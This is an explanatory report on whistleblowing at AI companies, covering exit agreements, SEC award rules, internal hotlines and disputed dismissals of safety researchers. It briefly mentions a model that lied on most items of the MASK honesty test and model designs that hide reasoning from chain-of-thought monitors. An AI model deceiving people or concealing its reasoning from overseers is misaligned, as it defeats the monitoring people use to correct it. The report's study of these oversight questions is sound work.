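Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI for two years and announced his resignation in April 2024. On May 11 he confirmed on LessWrong, an online forum, that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing the company. He said the equity he gave up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He wrote that he didn't yet know what he would want to say, and he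 wasn't trying to publish a particular secret. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

On May 17, 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Because of this secrecy, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees who stayed silent had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them.

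Vox then reported on company documents. In one letter, OpenAI told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days or lose their vested equity. In two cases it gave people only seven days to accept the papers and resisted when they asked for more time to consult a lawyer. When one man refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat, saying he could keep his shares but couldn't take part in future sales organised by the company. OpenAI was privately owned, so those sales were the main way for employees to turn shares into cash.

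OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on May 18. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then reported that Altman had signed incorporation documents in April 2023 that gave the company power to cancel equity. OpenAI didn't directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without his knowledge. His signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he had read or remembered every clause.

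Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later made a stronger allegation in a court declaration, claiming that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). The declaration is evidence from a former employee, not an independent finding, and it supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, by the time he made it.

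On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it hadn't cancelled any vested equity and wouldn't, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from the standard papers and release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to CNBC. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of former employees. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, and counts only five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

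Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, but he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign the agreement. If everyone had followed their financial interest, the agreement would probably have stayed secret for longer.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, four of them current OpenAI employees. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

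- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to provide an anonymous way to report concerns;
- to support a culture of open criticism; and
- not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and had an anonymous hotline for employees.

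Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the letter for accusing the company of recklessness without giving many details. Confidentiality agreements plausibly explain the omission, but an agency still can't verify a general complaint about a company's culture. The letter was better evidence that employees felt unable to speak than that any particular safety claim was false.

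Several signatories have done well since. Kokotajlo runs a research organisation, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind. By contrast, most of the named employees in Dyck and colleagues' study of corporate fraud said their jobs had suffered. AI researchers may have more options because companies compete to hire them. But signing a general letter is less provocative than giving an agency a company's test logs. The careers of the named signatories also don't show what happened to those who stayed anonymous.

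### The complaint to the SEC and Rule 21F-17

In July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers sent the SEC a letter asking it to investigate OpenAI's agreements with employees (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). They alleged that employees had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the agreements made employees give up any government award (Law360, *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, 2024). OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit process.

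The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to "impede" a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. The rule specifically covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to impede such communication.

A company can break the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers even if it silences nobody. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering contractor, $130,000 over a form used in internal investigations. The form threatened employees with discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission, though the SEC knew of nobody the form had stopped from reporting. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, because its exit agreements made employees waive whistleblower awards. J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million in 2024 over agreements with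 clients.

These cases suggest that OpenAI couldn't defend itself on the grounds that it is private or that it has never cancelled anyone's equity. But the complaint remains an allegation, since the SEC has announced no action against the company and no outcome is public.

The SEC's whistleblower rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. An agreement could comply with it and still forbid a former employee from criticising the company to a reporter. California law also restricts contracts that would stop employees from reporting to the government, but it doesn't give them a general right to speak publicly.

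### What companies have good reason to keep secret

A confidentiality agreement can properly cover trade secrets, dangerous test transcripts and security details, such as how a developer stores a model's weights.

A non-disparagement clause, by contrast, forbids criticism. The Institute for Law & AI points out that OpenAI's would have stopped former employees from criticising the company even on the basis of publicly known facts. If a former Larkfield engineer reads the published card and says she thinks the company's biology tests are poor, she reveals no secret, so a clause that forbids her to say so protects only Larkfield's reputation.

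The score of 72 is harder to classify. Publishing it wouldn't reveal how Larkfield removed L4's refusals or how to make a pathogen, but criminals would learn that L4 was worth jailbreaking. A normal confidentiality agreement would probably cover the score. The "Right to Warn" principles might allow the researcher to publish it after other channels had failed, but they don't specify who decides when those channels have failed. An agreement can avoid much of this problem by expressly allowing confidential reports to authorities, who can check the score without publishing the answers.

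Even a clause that a court would refuse to enforce can keep an employee quiet, because she would have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether it is enforceable. Clear wording therefore matters. AIWI reports that the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave only Anthropic full marks for stating that its agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored 7 out of 10, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero because they disclosed no such protection. The scores measure what companies have published, so they don't show how the companies treat employees who report concerns.

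### When the government pays for information

The SEC must pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects if she voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. If Larkfield had misled investors with its card and paid a $10 million penalty, the award would be between $1 million and $3 million.

An employee who reports to her company first could lose an SEC whistleblower award if she doesn't also report to the SEC in time. In the D.C. Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), an employee had complained only to her company. The company told the government, and the SEC recovered a penalty. She then asked for an award and got nothing, because the SEC's rules require someone who reports internally to give the agency the same information within 120 days.

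Another claimant took his information to the news media, and the coverage led the SEC to open an investigation. A congressional committee and then SEC staff contacted him before he filed a formal tip. In *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Rogers (2026) agreed with the agency that he hadn't come forward "voluntarily" under its rules, but found that the SEC hadn't properly explained why it refused him an exemption, and sent that question back. He could have spoken to reporters and stayed eligible if he had also told the SEC before officials approached him.

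Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower instead files a lawsuit on the government's behalf, initially in secret, and the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. The whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the department joins, and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. The Act applies only if the company made a false claim for government money. The researcher might have a case if Larkfield had sold L4 to a federal agency by falsely certifying that the model had passed the tests in its safety framework, but not if it had sold the model only to private customers.

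An employee who reports a violation of an AI safety statute may earn nothing for it. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties but gives the whistleblower no share. The SEC can sometimes pay whistleblowers for cases that other authorities bring, but a civil suit by a state attorney general doesn't qualify. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would compensate whistleblowers for retaliation but wouldn't reward them for the information.

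Adding the SEC's percentages to SB 53 would also achieve little. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the largest award would be $300,000, less than the $850,000 the researcher in the example above expected to lose. A single maximum penalty also wouldn't meet the SEC's threshold, which requires more than $1 million.

### Do awards expose more deception?

The argument for awards has four premises. Employees have information that helps authorities enforce the law. Some of them stay silent because they would lose too much by reporting. Some of these employees will report if they are offered money. Enough of the additional reports are accurate to justify the cost of checking them all.

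Good evidence suggests that employees' information helps enforcement. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, compared American cases with and without employee whistleblowers. In cases with whistleblowers, enforcement began sooner, companies and managers received larger penalties, and the guilty received longer prison sentences. But whistleblowers may be more likely to report serious frauds, which would bring harsher penalties anyway. Most of the cases also predate the SEC's award programme, so the study offers little evidence on whether paying whistleblowers leads more people to come forward.

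OpenAI's agreements clearly show what employees risked by speaking, but nobody can count those who would have reported something without the agreements. Most people who signed may have had nothing to report.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides the best evidence that money changes behaviour. It studies appeals court decisions that strengthened the financial incentives under the False Claims Act in some parts of the United States. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits after these decisions. This evidence is more convincing than the health care comparison in Dyck and colleagues, because the incentives changed while the industries stayed the same. The study also supports the premise about accuracy, since the Justice Department joined, and companies settled, a larger share of the suits.

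Neither study covers AI safety. The government can often establish what it should have paid on a false bill, but a dispute over whether L4 gives "meaningful" help to a novice would be harder to settle. Higher awards might therefore bring in more reports that nobody could resolve.

An award also has to be likely enough to affect the decision, and the SEC's payments have fallen sharply. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, gives these totals for fiscal years, which end in September:

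| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 |
| 2026, to August 10 | $88 million | 25, plus two orders with undisclosed amounts |

Three people received nearly 90 percent of the SEC's 2026 whistleblower award money. The largest award, over $50 million, was for a tip about a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). Wang's article appeared in Whistleblower Network News, which favours larger awards, but the article's 2025 figures match the government's.

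The SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275 in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It received about 27,000 tips that year, some 12,000 of them from two people. Without those 12,000, there were roughly 300 tips for every award. This ratio is only a rough guide, because awards concern tips from earlier years and a researcher with dated logs has a better chance than most. Even so, the 5 percent in the example may be too high. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) reports that the SEC also brought 22 percent fewer enforcement actions than in the previous year and closed 1,095 matters without bringing one.

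### False reports and bypassed managers

Critics worry that awards will attract false accusations. The two people who sent 12,000 tips show how easily someone can burden an agency, although the SEC does not say in its report that their tips were dishonest. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. It also pays only after a successful case, so an invented accusation is unlikely to earn anything. Honest mistakes are a greater concern at an AI company, where investigating a groundless report might take experts away from a real danger.

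A second worry is that employees will go straight to the government with problems a manager could have fixed quickly. The SEC tries to prevent this by counting internal reporting in an employee's favour when it sets the award percentage. In earlier annual reports, it said that about four in five insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns within the company. Those figures cover only people who won awards, but they suggest that the prospect of money doesn't usually stop employees from telling a manager.

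Awards can also give an employee a reason to delay reporting, because a larger fraud may lead to a larger penalty and so a larger award. The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal 2025 for unreasonable delay. Waiting could be more harmful in an AI case, since a later penalty would not undo the release of a dangerous model.

If Larkfield's researcher believes the company has misled investors, she can tell her manager and write to the SEC on the same day. That would keep her eligible for an award, give her Dodd-Frank's protection from the start and leave Larkfield a chance to correct the card.

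## Internal channels and employees who raised concerns at AI companies

If Larkfield's researcher tells only her manager about the score of 72, the company decides who looks into it. If she also writes to the SEC, an official can demand the logs whatever Larkfield decides. An employee with a safety concern has five main routes, which differ mostly in who controls what happens next:

- Internal reporting. She tells a manager, a hotline or the board, and the company runs any investigation.
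- Reporting to an authority. She tells an agency, which may be able to demand documents and punish the company.
- Leaking. She gives a reporter or another outsider confidential information without permission. The story may reach everyone at once, but the company may try to find and dismiss her.
- Public resignation. She leaves and explains why. The company can no longer dismiss her, but she must still keep its secrets, so she usually offers opinions without documents.
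- Authorised work with outside researchers. The company asks her to share information with an evaluator, and she is safe as long as she stays within that permission.

An employee and her employer may disagree about which route she took. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, but the researchers maintain that their contact with outsiders was part of their jobs.

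### How an internal channel works

A report to a company hotline usually goes through five stages:

1. Intake. The employee phones or fills in a web form. An outside firm often runs the system and gives her a case number, so that she can answer questions without giving her name.
2. Triage. A lawyer or compliance officer decides how serious the report is and who should handle it.
3. Investigation. Somebody secures the documents and interviews witnesses.
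4. Decision. Management decides whether the report is right and what to change.
5. Reporting to the board. An officer summarises the case for the directors or one of their committees.

Suppose the researcher reports that L4's system card omits a test. A company lawyer, who knows little about biology tests, sends the report to the head of safety, who approved the card. He replies that the graders were too generous and that his team will repeat the test. The lawyer closes the case as "already being addressed". The directors later see a table that lists one safety report as resolved, and although nobody has lied to them, they have never heard of the 72.

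Larkfield could avoid this by barring anyone who approved a disputed claim from investigating it, and by letting a board committee read the original reports and hire its own experts. Even outside investigators need witnesses who feel able to talk. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him, outside investigators found that his conduct didn't require his removal. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (2024) cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

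Anonymity is weak in a small team, and each detail in a report makes it weaker. If five people know about the 72 but only three can open the test log, a report that quotes the log leaves three suspects. If one of those three objected to the card in a meeting, her managers will think they know who wrote the report, rightly or wrongly. They can reach that conclusion without asking the hotline firm for a name.

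She could protect herself by leaving out the score, but the investigator would then have much less to check. It is better for several witnesses to report together, or for the investigator to request the logs of every recent biology test so that the request doesn't point to one person.

### What the companies promise

In 2024 senators asked OpenAI how its staff could raise safety concerns, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether it followed the same practices itself. According to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*, the letter came after employees warned that the company had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* later that year.

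The table compares what the five companies had published by the end of 2025.

| Company | Document | What it offers an employee |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) and *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | An anonymous line, a ban on retaliation, and a promise to investigate reported breaches of the framework |
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (2025) | Anonymous reports of breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to the board if the report is about that officer |
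| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | A company helpline and a ban on retaliation, not written for AI safety |
| Meta | Meta's general code of conduct | General reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, not written for AI safety |
| xAI | *Risk Management Framework* (2025) | Anonymous reports of breaches, with protection from retaliation |

Anthropic's rule is the most specific because it names who receives reports and lets employees bypass him. Most reports still go to the officer responsible for carrying out the policy, who may have approved the decision in question. A general code like Google's or Meta's may work just as well in practice, but an employee who thinks a capability test was misreported has to guess whether a compliance officer will understand the problem.

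Alphabet and Meta are listed companies, so federal law also requires their boards' audit committees to accept confidential, anonymous complaints about accounting. A complaint about a misleading system card wouldn't normally qualify. SB 53 now requires all five companies to have at least an anonymous channel.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the companies follow these policies. In these documents, none of the five companies commits to publishing how many safety reports it receives, how many it confirms or what happens to the people who make them.

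### What hotline records show

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) tested whether managers should take a silent hotline as good news. Using records from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other companies, they compared how heavily listed American companies used their hotlines with the lawsuits and government fines those companies later faced, allowing for other differences between the companies.

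Companies with more internal hotline reports had fewer legal problems. In a 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, based on more than 1.2 million reports, Stubben and Welch compared companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, which is roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than five-sixths of other companies do. The heavier users had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements.

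Employees probably report more when they trust the channel, which lets managers fix problems before anyone sues. But well-run companies may also just get more reports and fewer lawsuits, in which case encouraging employees at a badly run company to report more wouldn't help. Most hotline reports also concern ordinary workplace matters, and a hidden test result like Larkfield's might never lead to a lawsuit. The study is therefore good evidence that a lack of reports shouldn't be treated as a sign of honesty, but it does little to show that a hotline would expose a false safety claim.

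Stubben and Welch found that managers confirmed secondhand reports more often than firsthand ones. A compliance officer at Larkfield would be wrong to dismiss a product engineer's report just because the engineer hadn't run the test herself.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

Retaliation and ordinary discipline can look alike from outside. A company that wants to remove a critic may look for a rule she has broken, and critics do sometimes break rules. The most useful evidence is when the company began to act against her, whether it punished others for the same conduct, and what the decision-makers knew about her concern.

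In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, citing The Information, reported that the firings followed an internal investigation and that it wasn't clear what the two had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people.

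Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to better protect its model weights and research secrets from foreign spies, especially Chinese ones. He sent it to the board after a major security incident, and he says human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. Before his dismissal, investigators questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

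OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was a document he had shared outside the company. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), he described it as a harmless brainstorming document shared with three external researchers. He also claims OpenAI told him that it dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns hadn't led to his departure, and disputed his description of its security.

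The memo warned about weak security, which is dangerous but isn't in itself a misrepresentation. It would have been evidence of one if OpenAI had been assuring customers or investors that its secrets were well protected. The dispute over his dismissal would be easier to settle with the document itself, the text of the earlier warning, and records of how OpenAI treated other researchers who sent drafts to outsiders. If OpenAI had tolerated this from everyone else, the leak would look like a pretext for dismissing him.

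### An OpenAI vice president, January 2026

Ryan Beiermeister led product policy at OpenAI until the company dismissed her in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. She worried that it could harm users and that the company couldn't reliably keep it from teenagers or block material involving child exploitation.

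The newspaper reported that OpenAI dismissed her on the grounds that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation absolutely false. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Her concern was about a product that OpenAI hadn't yet launched, so there was little for the public to be misled about. If the company had later told parents that its age checks worked, her warnings could have helped show that it knew otherwise. The date of the colleague's complaint matters most here. The complaint would support OpenAI if he made it before she objected and someone with no interest in the launch investigated it, but it would support her if managers solicited it afterwards.

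### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, June 2026

Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, sued the company and its owner SpaceX in a California court on June 9, 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) summarises the complaint. Kim alleges that Elon Musk expected xAI to test its models properly, but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, disregarded this and rejected the safety measures Kim proposed for its chatbot, Grok. He says Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. The companies didn't immediately comment, so the public account gives only Kim's side.

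Kim's lawyers wrote that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law, in ways that ranged from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. They probably chose this wording because California's general whistleblower law protects reports of legal violations, and a complaint that Grok was merely unsafe might not qualify.

The allegations reported so far are about neglect, not false statements. They would support a claim of misrepresentation if xAI had told the public it ran tests that Ba had refused to allow. The timing supports Kim's claim of retaliation, but xAI could respond with earlier messages showing that Ba had already decided to dismiss him for poor work. Kim would want evidence that Ba knew what was in the presentation.

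### Employees who resigned in public

When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, he complained that it had been "struggling for compute". Transformer points out that OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the company's computing power. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had more to do. Leike's complaint was closer to an allegation of misrepresentation than most resignation statements are, because it could be checked against a public promise. Records of how OpenAI allocated its computing power would show whether it had broken the promise, but showing that the promise was false when made would take evidence of what managers intended at the time.

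Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, AP reported, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Neither company immediately commented, although Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

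Coxon's main claims were predictions and judgements about priorities, which an agency couldn't verify by asking for a document. An agency could check a claim that Anthropic had knowingly put speed first after announcing the opposite, but the statements AP quotes contain no evidence of that. He chose to leave, so retaliation would be an issue only if the company had pushed him out or punished him afterwards.

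David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports, called system cards, that OpenAI publishes with its models, so he was well placed to know whether one was misleading. After leaving in 2026, he described a "broken" company culture in an essay for The Atlantic. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* summarises his argument that OpenAI moves from launch to launch without enough care, and that AI companies need overlapping safeguards like those at a nuclear plant or a busy airport. The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

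That summary contains no accusation that OpenAI published a false report. This is only slight evidence that Robinson didn't know of one, because he would have had to keep confidential test results out of the essay. A regulator could learn more by asking him which findings his colleagues removed from drafts, and why.

### OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni studied how people and software can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, for signs of misbehaviour. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

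*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened. That summer, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

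By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Meanwhile, METR had hired Greenblatt for its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that inquiry. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

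On September 1 The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the reporting confused, but OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, on October 1, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings held at the same time.

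### What the three say OpenAI told them

Korbak posted his account on October 8, and The Indian Express (2026) reproduced it. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had repeatedly warned that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

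Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. He also says the investigators had named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information confidential material.

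Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove her access, but nobody did. She later opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive at once and asked IT again to remove her access. But an OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. Either OpenAI objected to something Wang did with the email, or the reason she remembers wasn't the company's main one.

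### The letter of October 8 and OpenAI's answer

The three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. If conduct that was normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, they argued, nobody at OpenAI could tell where the line was. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source of the Astra story or dealing with outsiders beyond their mandate. They asked the company to:

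- keep its promise to host outside safety assessors;
- preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models; and
- let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the safety field.

OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on October 9. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions weren't made because anyone had raised safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it was completing contracts with outside assessors. They also agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models required an industry-wide commitment. KJZZ reports that the company told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company later spoke of a "pattern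 of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but gave the public no details.

The two sides' accounts agree on several points:

- OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation.
- Korbak was an authorised contact for METR.
- Some of the researchers used disappearing Signal messages with Greenblatt.
- All three had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI says it valued them for it.

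They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule, and whether that was why OpenAI dismissed them.

### Discipline, retaliation or a mistake

The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is the Signal messages. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved Signal for such work, though it said this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. But a developer has good reason to keep records of what its staff tell outsiders during a security investigation, and the deleted messages could have proved a leak or cleared the researchers.

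In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), who support AI whistleblowers, find OpenAI's account hard to believe. They note that two days before OpenAI dismissed a man who had worked with outside evaluators, its president signed a White House accord promising outside evaluation. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but the argument proves less than it seems to, because a company can promise evaluators access without letting each employee choose what to share and on which app.

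Balesni has raised a third possibility, saying part of him hoped the dismissals came from a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. If managers honestly but wrongly believed the three had leaked, the dismissals would be unfair but not an attempt to punish them for their concerns.

Several records would help to decide between these explanations:

- the written policy on Signal and outside contacts in August 2026, and any exceptions managers had allowed;
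- the message that Balesni says authorised him to speak to Greenblatt;
- Wang's requests to the IT department;
- the results for the other employees OpenAI questioned, especially any who had used Signal but hadn't criticised the company's plans; and
- internal messages from before the leak inquiry about whether to keep the three.

OpenAI holds most of the relevant evidence. If others had done the same things and kept their jobs, that would strongly suggest retaliation, while a clear rule that the company had enforced before would strongly support OpenAI. Even if OpenAI proved a violation, it might still have to show that it would have dismissed the three employees had they not complained.

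The researchers' legal position also depends on whom they told. Their warnings to managers and directors could be protected disclosures, but their messages to Greenblatt about a design proposal probably aren't, because none of the American laws discussed earlier covers disclosures to a private evaluator.

The three were worried less about misrepresentation than about future models being harder to monitor, which would be dangerous even if OpenAI described them accurately. Turner and colleagues complain that the company released Astra two days after Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody could monitor. The release may have gone against OpenAI's stated aim, but Turner and colleagues also note that the company acknowledged in its own report that Astra was harder to monitor.

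### What followed the dismissals

On October 29, 2026, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by November 13. As far as is publicly known, no court or agency had ruled on the dismissals by late November, and none of the three had sued.

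Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar on August 31.

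If the report is accurate, the employees' warnings passed the first four of the six steps and reached people with the power to act. The warnings could also matter in California's lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls. A dated warning that the monitoring was inadequate would help show what executives knew when they gave those assurances. An internal report that changes nothing at the time can still become evidence later if somebody keeps a copy and an investigator knows to ask for it.

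Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors. Anthropic took a step towards this in October, when it gave METR staff broad access and told its own employees to share information with them except in listed categories, such as model architectures. An employee could still misjudge a borderline case, but she could cite a written rule.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Staff from one of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), HeadTopics' repost of an NPR report. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Apollo also can't publish a finding based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI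 formally confirms the finding or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The rule about unapproved contacts may help OpenAI protect trade secrets. But an employee who isn't on the approved list can't tell Apollo in confidence that a published safety claim is false, and she would be better protected if she told the attorney general.

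## Outside analysts working without company access

Apollo Research accepted limits on whom its staff may talk to at OpenAI in return for access to the company. Outside analysts have no access to lose and sign no such agreement, but they have to work from published documents, the model the company sells, the records of people the model has affected, and filings to investors. Harry Markopolos worked out Madoff's fraud from similar material.

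### Comparing a safety framework with a system card

The easiest method requires only two documents, the company's framework and the model's system card. The analyst finds the version of the framework that applied on the day of the release, lists what it requires for that kind of model, and looks in the system card for a passage about each item. She then asks the company about anything missing.

Larkfield's framework calls for a biology test with refusals removed, and its card gives a score of 31 without mentioning such a test. An analyst who notices this can prove that the card is incomplete, but she can't tell from the two documents whether Larkfield skipped the test, L4 passed it or L4 failed it. Asking Larkfield about the test could still be useful. The company would have to correct the card, refuse to answer or lie in writing, and a written lie is easier to prove than a misleading omission.

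The method works best when the framework sets a numerical limit. Gallagher gives an example from xAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025 the company published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. Because the limit was a number, xAI could dispute whether the rule covered the model, but not whether the score exceeded the limit.

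### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

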